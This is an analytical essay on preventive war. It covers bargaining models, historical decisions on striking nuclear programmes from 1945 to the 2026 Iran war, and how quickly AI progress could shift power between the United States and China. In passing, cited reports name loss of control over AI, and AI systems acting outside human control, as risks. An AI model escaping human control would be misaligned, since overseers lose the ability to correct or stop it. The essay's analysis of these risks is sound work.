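So even a state in steep decline would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of escaping retaliation. If the loss from a nuclear disaster were 1,000, the state would have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure. This is close to Waltz's view that an attacker needs near certainty. Powell's condition leads to a similar conclusion. In one version of his model, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future. War is then certain if the change in the probability of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is greater than *d*. A probability can't change by more than 1, so if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to meet the condition.

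The most dangerous shift may be in the chance of retaliation. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.6, but its rival is about to complete a secure second-strike force. If the state attacks, the chance that its rival retaliates is 3 per cent this year and 100 per cent from next year. Fighting now is worth 3 to the state and waiting is worth at most 1, so it attacks, even though the conventional balance has not changed.

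The example probably overstates how tempting these attacks are, because it assumes a state that would no longer choose war must give up everything. Taking everything from a state with nuclear weapons would be very dangerous because, as Schelling argued, a war can start without anyone deciding to start it. A nuclear state that falls behind in other ways can therefore expect a tolerable peace, provided enough of its weapons would survive an attack.

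### When a state suspects a shift but can't see it

In the examples so far, both governments know that the shift is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, fast shifts come from decisions to build up military power rather than from economic growth. If other states can see a build-up begin, they can deter it by threatening to attack before it is finished, and peace holds however large the shift would have been. But if the build-up is hard to detect, a government may hope to complete it in secret, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

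The worked example, without nuclear retaliation, shows roughly how much suspicion is enough to make war a state's better choice. Fighting is worth 5. Waiting is worth at most 3.7 if the rival is secretly building a weapon that will cut the state's chance of winning to 0.4, and at most 5.5 if it isn't. Fighting is therefore the better choice once the chance of a secret programme is above about 28 per cent. If the weapon would cut the chance of winning to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

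In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the American invasion of 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration worried more about even a small chance of an Iraqi nuclear bomb. Inspectors couldn't rule one out, and the administration expected to win without heavy losses. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States didn't attack it because North Korea could have done too much damage with its conventional weapons.

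Debs and Monteiro were answering the political scientist David Lake, who puts more weight on bias and self-delusion because the US administration ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programme. They reply that a government can act rationally on beliefs that prove wrong, but concede that their approach can't explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. This is a large concession, because a government that rates the danger high enough can justify a war on almost any suspicion.

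Uncertainty can also prevent wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on sudden changes in power, models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present strength. It finds that earlier models predict too many wars because they assume that states know about shifts in advance. In the example above, a state that saw a 20 per cent chance of a shift would wait, even if the shift then happened. So better information favours peace when the suspected state is innocent or could still be deterred, but it may make war more likely when nobody can stop the shift.

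These models are more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers the probability of preventive war over AGI low in absolute terms.

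### Do rising powers bring war?

A broader and more famous claim is that war usually follows when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The political scientist Graham Allison calls this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, produced by Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 such rivalries in the past five hundred years and finds that 12 ended in war. *War with China*, a review of Allison's book, quotes his view that a war between the United States and China is "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow".

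*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) argues that Allison's count can't support a prediction such as a 75 per cent chance of war, because his definitions are unclear, he leaves out other causes of war, and his choice of cases is biased. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) also objects to the choice of cases and to the way Allison measures power.

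The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* answers that selection bias doesn't arise, because the project looked for every case rather than a sample. That answer holds only if other people applying the same rule would find the same cases. A commentary by RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs in the seventeenth century but not Prussia's challenge to Austria in the nineteenth. Allison also replaced one peaceful case with another between a 2015 article and his 2017 book. Prussia and Austria went to war, so adding them would raise the count of wars to 13 out of 17. The omission therefore suggests that the rule is vague, not that Allison picked cases to exaggerate the danger.

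A more serious problem is that the count has no comparison group. Great powers used to fight often, and some of their rivalries lasted for decades. If any two rival powers had a 3 per cent chance of war each year, whether or not one was rising, 78 per cent of such pairs would fight within 50 years, slightly more than Allison's 75 per cent. To show that rising powers make war more likely, he would also need to count how often great powers went to war when their relative strength was stable.

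Only two of the 16 rivalries began after the Second World War: the Soviet challenge to the United States and the rise of reunited Germany relative to Britain and France. Neither led to war, whereas 12 of the 14 earlier rivalries did. From the worked example, we would expect such a change once war became far more destructive, but two cases are too few to establish it, and Germany had many other reasons not to fight its allies.

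The bargaining theory predicts a danger of war when power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate its rival, not whenever one state overtakes another. China's share of world power rose by less than half a percentage point a year between 1989 and 2016, according to the index that Anderson and colleagues used. The index doesn't measure the odds of winning a war, but a rise that slow gives both governments time to adjust. They would have much less time if the same total shift happened within a year or two.

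## When nuclear weapons shifted power, did states strike first?

A state's first nuclear weapons can change the balance of power within a year or two, so the spread of nuclear weapons is the closest test we have of what governments do in a fast transition. In the earliest and biggest case, the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, leaders in Washington distrusted the Soviet Union and expected it to build a bomb too. A preventive war would have fitted the theory well, but the United States did not start one.

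### The American monopoly

The American monopoly was weaker than it looked. Washington kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades, until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the early figures in 1993 (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). The official column below comes from her department's fact sheet, DOE (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but the department's count is probably more accurate because it inherited the records of the agency that made the bombs.

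| Year | Official stockpile | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Many of these bombs were not ready to use. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The historian David Rosenberg found that putting one together took 39 men more than two days, and that the country had only about 30 bombers able to carry one, all at a single base in New Mexico. When the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade of 1948, none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

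*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) calls the American strategy of 1948 to 1953 the "atomic blitz". A war plan from December 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, though the United States had about 50 bombs at the time. In May 1949 a military committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that it expected such an attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

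Those deaths would have been 1 to 2 per cent of the Soviet population, a small fraction of Soviet losses in the Second World War and far below the standard McNamara later set for deterrence. The Joint Chiefs accepted the committee's view and assumed in their next war plan that bombing alone would not bring victory.

### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, with conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb. It would inspect every country and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

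Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. He also refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

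The dispute over who should act first was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work on the bomb while the Americans still had theirs. If the Americans had then changed their minds, the Soviets would have had no bomb and would have already revealed the locations of their laboratories and factories to a hostile air force. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed while a closed country remained free to build bombs in secret. Even if the Americans had disarmed honestly, their engineers would still have known how to build more bombs.

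But we can't be sure that the plan failed because of the commitment problem, since neither government seems to have wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. Baruch had made the plan harder for Moscow to accept by adding the ban on vetoes to an earlier draft, written by a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer.

### The surprise of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. On 3 September, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test, but the Central Intelligence Agency repeated its mid-1953 estimate in a paper dated 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

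This mistake probably made a preventive war less likely. Debs and Monteiro describe governments that are unsure whether a rival has a nuclear programme at all. Washington knew that the Soviet programme existed but overestimated how much time was left. A government that thinks it has four more years of monopoly has little reason to start a terrible war this year, and by the time it discovers its error, the monopoly is gone.

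### Who wanted to strike, or to threaten it?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should use its monopoly on nuclear weapons to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy. If the Soviets refused, he said, the West should be willing to go to war. He thought they would probably give in. Russell later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview.

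John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, favoured an attack. *Life* magazine printed his best-known remark after his death in 1957: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American military planners after 1945 and influenced their work. He adds that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

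In the summer of 1950, soon after the Korean War began, two senior American officials spoke openly about starting a war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and Matthews later became ambassador to Ireland. A few days after the speech, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him. Truman then said in a radio address that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

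### Why did Washington hold back?

By then officials had written down the case against striking first. After the Soviet test Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that produced the secret paper NSC-68 in April 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. NSC-68 estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs, enough to seriously damage the United States.

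Nitze's team still rejected a preventive attack, mainly because they thought it wouldn't work. The United States could hit the Soviet Union hard, but they expected that the Kremlin would probably not surrender and that its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that even a victory would make it hard for the United States to build a decent peace. They recommended a large military build-up instead.

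In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), Marc Trachtenberg finds that senior American officials thought constantly about how the nuclear balance was shifting, and that many of them took preventive war more seriously than historians had supposed. The asset in the title is the American nuclear lead, which was valuable but bound to shrink. In 1950 officials felt the country was too weak for a showdown and wanted to delay one until it had rearmed. By 1952 and 1953 the country was much stronger, and they were more willing to risk a wider war in Korea.

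The American lead in bombs was therefore more useful after the nuclear monopoly ended than during it. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States had 170 bombs in 1949, 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 50 in 1952, and the Soviet Union had few good ways to get those bombs to America.

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, near the height of this advantage. In September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary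 to American principles.

Around the end of 1954, Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war. He had asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a victory that left the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, with no government and no communications.

The usual explanations for American restraint don't all apply to the same years. A shortage of bombs helps to explain why the United States didn't attack in 1946, but not why it didn't in 1952. Poor intelligence mattered throughout, because the United States had no spy satellites and planners relied partly on captured German photographs to find their targets. The Soviet army also mattered throughout, because it would probably have responded to an attack by taking western Europe, which the Americans had just helped to free and were paying to rebuild. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against America's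 allies even before it had a bomb.

The moral objection is harder to judge because the people who made it usually had practical objections too. Gentile's finding is some evidence that it was real, since officers would have had no reason to be cryptic if the ideal had no force. But the reason that best fits the whole period is that nobody could see how to finish the war. The worked example in the previous section assumed that war settles a rivalry for good, while American planners expected that it would not.

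### China's bomb

China was a much weaker target in the early 1960s. President Kennedy worried intensely about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent one or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs this history and describes planning for air strikes and for sabotage by commandos from Taiwan.

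A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, wrote the main argument against these schemes. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia for many years, because the United States could deter its use. He also thought an attack would do serious political damage and would probably only delay China, since it could rebuild. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China's nuclear test go ahead than attack without provocation.

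China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it was made from uranium. A strike on the plants they thought most important might therefore have missed the source of the material.

Five years later, after the fighting on Zhenbao island, the Soviet Union considered its own attack on the Chinese sites. In August 1969 a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react. The Nixon administration signalled that it would oppose an attack. The Soviet Union had better information than the Americans had in 1964, because its engineers had helped to build the Chinese programme before the two countries fell out. But China now had a few nuclear weapons as well as a huge army. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was planning an attack or trying to frighten Beijing into talks, which began that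 autumn.

### The programmes that states did attack

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and in no position to open another front. The raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by less than it seemed to. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's work on a bomb had lacked direction before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a determined programme in secret. That programme was well advanced when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

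Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor went better. Early that year, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in Syria's eastern desert, showing that Syria was building a reactor there with North Korean help. President Bush declined to bomb it, partly because American analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor in September, and Syria didn't rebuild it. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate.

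North Korea had a reactor too, at Yongbyon, and in June 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to destroy it. The attack looked easy, but North Korea could retaliate by shelling Seoul with artillery. American commanders estimated that the first 90 days of a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and helped arrange a deal that froze the reactor until 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

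### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant but one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the day before the bombing began. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but they have never seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

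The bombing also left the outside world without most of its knowledge of the programme. Before the bombing, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they have since been unable to confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual yardstick.

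The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. In his address announcing the war, printed in full in AP's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), President Trump spoke of "imminent threats", which is the language of pre-emption. But he also warned of missiles that could "soon" reach America and said, "we're doing this not for now. We're doing this for the future", which is a plain statement of preventive war. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists four official aims: destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, destroy its navy, stop its allied militias from threatening the region, and guarantee that it never gets a nuclear weapon. Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government, so the war had purposes beyond stopping a bomb.

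Iran hit back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In June the two governments reached a preliminary deal that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The deal lasted only weeks. Trump declared the truce over in July, according to Holland and Alashray's *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026).

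The war was still going on in early December 2026. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, and that Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense". An American blockade had turned back 163 ships, and oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, describes the heaviest fighting since the summer, with at least 15 commercial ships hit in the second half of November and American air strikes almost every other day.

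The attacks have clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, has seen no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged sites. That is some evidence against Trump's claim in February that Iran was rebuilding, but Grossi's inspectors can't visit those sites and might not know about new ones.

It is much less clear that the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely in the long run. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says Iran's nuclear doctrine has not changed "for now". Iran insists on keeping its uranium, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, will not consider the war over until the uranium leaves the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran will not allow any enriched nuclear material to leave the country*.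 The first campaign also left both attackers less able to monitor what Iran was doing, which gives them more reason to attack on suspicion.

### Did strikes fall on states that couldn't hit back?

| Target | State considering attack | Relative strength | Target's ability to retaliate | Intelligence | Decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | United States | Stronger in the air, weaker on land in Europe | Could overrun western Europe; some bombs from 1949 | Poor | No attack | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
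| China, 1963–64 | United States | Far stronger | Could attack American allies in Asia | Fair, but wrong about the type of bomb | No attack | Chinese bomb in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Far stronger | A few nuclear weapons and a huge army | Probably good | Threats only | Border talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Stronger | Little, while fighting Iran | Good on the reactor | Attack | Reactor destroyed, secret programme followed |
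| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Far stronger | Artillery in range of Seoul | Good on the reactor, uncertain on plutonium | No attack | Freeze until 2002, bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Stronger | Some missiles | Very good | Attack | Programme ended |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and United States | Far stronger | Missiles | Very good on the plants | Attack | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |
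| Iran, 2026 | Israel and United States | Far stronger | Missiles, drones, control of the strait | Disputed | Attack | War unfinished in December 2026 |

On the whole, states did not attack rivals that could do them great harm in return. No government in the table attacked a country that had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union and North Korea escaped attack before they had them, when they could already do enormous harm by other means. In the early 1980s India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but seems to have dropped the idea largely because Pakistan could have bombed Indian reactors in reply. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

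Iran fits this explanation less well. It had thousands of missiles and could disrupt the world's oil supply, but it was attacked anyway. The attackers may have expected Iran to do less damage than it did, or they may have thought the damage was worth bearing. A conventional threat may deter only when it is as certain and as large as North Korea's threat to Seoul.

China in 1964 doesn't fit either. The United States did not attack it, although it was weak, had no bomb yet and had quarrelled with its main ally. Judging by Robert Johnson's reasoning, this was because American officials didn't think a Chinese bomb would shift power much. A president with different beliefs might have acted. Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that such decisions depend heavily on what individual leaders think about nuclear proliferation, and Kennedy was keener on action than his successor,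 Lyndon Johnson.

The pattern in the table could also be explained by Israel's involvement. Israel took part in all four attacks and was not the state deciding in any of the other cases. It is small, its leaders have long said that they will not let an enemy in the region get the bomb, and it had fought or faced threats from all three targets. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that attacks on nuclear programmes, and serious plans for them, were more likely between 1941 and 2000 when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies were far apart and when the target was highly autocratic. But Israel's involvement can't explain every such attack, because in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, a weak state, over a suspected weapons programme without Israeli forces.

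The table may also be missing cases. We know about American planning in 1954 and 1964 because the archives are open, and other governments may have come close to attacking without leaving a public record.

Only the Soviet and Chinese cases are close comparisons for a contest between great powers. In those cases, one large state considered attacking another's nuclear programme on three occasions, and never did. If the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent each time, there would still have been a one in eight chance of no attacks. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, we can rule out only a chance above about 63 per cent on each occasion.

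Officials' beliefs at the time are more informative than the count. American leaders disliked the prospect of a Soviet or Chinese bomb, but most expected to be able to deter either country afterwards. The new nuclear power would be able to hurt the United States but not rule it. A government that expected its rival's new weapon to leave it defenceless would have had a much stronger reason to attack.

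## How fast and how far could AI shift power between states?

American officials expected to live with Soviet or Chinese nuclear weapons. Whether a government could live with a rival's AI in the same way depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring, and how soon.

The usual argument for a rapid shift has three steps. AI helps researchers build better AI. That AI speeds up other research and production, from chip design to shipbuilding. Governments and companies then turn the results into weapons, intelligence and wealth. But the gains can shrink at every step. A laboratory might develop AI five times faster but only double the speed at which engineers design a new missile. A military that takes ten years to buy a missile would then get it only a little sooner.

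*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that neither the United States nor China would become dominant just by building AGI. The AGI would have to do specific valuable jobs, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. The report considers five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that built AGI first, most obviously if it lost control of the AGI.

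### How large could a lead become?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compared the length of the leading project's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the leader is six months ahead and this transition takes three weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If the transition takes 20 years, rivals have time to copy, steal or buy what they lack, and several projects will probably be going through it at once. If it takes some months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

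Being first would not be enough by itself, as the American nuclear monopoly showed. A state with superintelligence would also need a weapon or method that it could produce quickly and use without ruining itself.

A lead of a few months can mean a large gap when progress is exponential. If a measured capability doubles every four months, a country *m* months ahead leads by a factor of 2^(*m*/4), so a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a twelve-month lead is a factor of 8. If both countries keep doubling at the same rate, the factor stays at 8. It grows only if the leader starts doubling faster than its rival. If the leader began doubling every two months while its rival still took four, the factor would rise from 8 to 64 in a year.

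A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates for the "time horizon" of AI models, a well-known measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down. Task length is also a poor measure of military power, because the number of ships a state has doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the programming jobs its models can handle.

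### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their own models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code themselves, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although the company used its own models to make the estimate. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

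Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and automating coding alone might not produce one. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before, so progress is only about 1.7 times as fast.

The work that remains may also be the hardest. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

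A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some idea of how much work further improvements take once the easiest have been made. Contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work. By that estimate, the whole gain took around 5,600 hours. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed, so an AI that wrote code faster but chose ideas no better would save only part of that time. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest when METR studied it.

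Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself by multiplying the strengths of the links in each feedback loop. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in research output improves AI by 0.8 per cent, the product is 0.4. An initial improvement of 1 per cent then leads to another of 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and so on, until the process dies out at a total of about 1.7 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

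They roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, because AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. In that case, the first step from AI to national power would succeed but the second would fail.

Much of the recent progress has come from buying more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. No country can sustain that growth for long without spending a rapidly growing share of its income on computing power. If spending levels off, better AI researchers may only make up for the slower growth in chips.

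Many AI researchers nevertheless expect a sharp acceleration later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half the participants saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the forecast also depends on factories and armies, which AI researchers know less about than AI.

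### Sudden weapons and slow shifts

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre (2025) of RAND asked what the government would do if an AI company could create the equivalent of a million programmers at the touch of a button, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, distinguishes two ways in which AGI could shift power.

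AGI could shift military power through a "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch a cyberattack in return. AGI could also cause a systemic shift, in which militaries adopt it widely and the basis of military competition changes. For example, it might become easier to find things than to hide them, or large numbers of cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones.

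A rival might not learn of a wonder weapon until its owner used it. A systemic shift would be easier to see, because it would show up in budgets, factories and military exercises, and it would probably take years. Governments would have more time to bargain over it.

Mitre's other three problems are non-experts using AGI to make dangerous weapons, AI systems acting outside human control, and instability during the race. He warns that during the race, what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. A state might attack because it feared a wonder weapon that didn't exist, much as the United States invaded Iraq over a weapons programme that had ended.

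Economic growth would produce a systemic shift. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 30 per cent a year thanks to AI while the other grows at 3 per cent, then after *t* years the first economy is (1.30/1.03)^*t* times as large as the second. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the faster country growing at 10 per cent, roughly China's rate during its boom.

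| Years | Size ratio at 30% against 3% | Slower country's share of their joint output | Size ratio at 10% against 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 44% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 33% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 9% | 1.9 |

Economists often treat growth of 30 per cent a year as "explosive" (Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). If one country grew that fast and each country's chance of winning a war matched its share of output, the slower country's chance would fall by about 6 percentage points in the first year. That is close to the drop that gave the declining state a reason to fight in the earlier bargaining example. In practice the military balance would change more slowly, because a country needs time to turn new output into military strength.

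### What would slow the conversion?

Factories take years to build. Sytsma cites projects in which chip plants took between 2.5 and 6.5 years, and data centres between 1.25 and 5.5 years. AI could shorten the design work, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. Rendall et al. report a similar objection from sceptics, that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

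Military organisations often change more slowly than factories. Mitre concludes from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, for instance, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were making better use of them. To use AI fully, an army might have to retrain its officers, abolish some of their jobs and trust machines with decisions that people now make. Some of the people it would need to persuade would lose their own jobs.

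Rivals can also copy the leader's technology. Soviet spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. AI may be even easier to steal, because a trained model is a file. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and Chinese officials have presumably considered doing the same with American AGI. But a country that steals a model also needs chips to run it, and a country that can run ten thousand copies is in a much weaker position than one that can run ten million.

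This is one reason the present gap between the United States and China is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI models on a combined index, gave the leading American model 58 points. The best open Chinese model scored about 46, according to its maker, Xiaomi. We can't convert those points into a lead in months, and they don't measure how many chips each country has.

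They also leave out what each country does with its models. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. China has concentrated more on spreading AI through its economy, and its "AI+" policy sets goals for doing so. If Mitre is right about adoption, China could gain a good deal of power from models somewhat worse than the best American ones.

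### When would a lead last?

Sytsma modelled two economies to study when a temporary lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. In the model, wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Imitation and saturated markets tend to shrink the lead.

Suppose that a lead in technology would fade by 20 per cent a year if nothing renewed it, and that a lead in use would fade equally fast. Write β for how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ for how strongly better technology widens its use. When there is enough hardware to go round, the lead grows by itself if

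β × ρ > 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap widens even though AI isn't improving itself. If both are 0.1, the follower catches up. A shortage of chips slows the leader but doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a richer country can spend its extra income on more chips, which earn it more income.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies moved back towards equality in about 20 per cent of the runs, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or two years. The leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond. A gap that size implies that the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining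 runs the gap was widening, but the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average.

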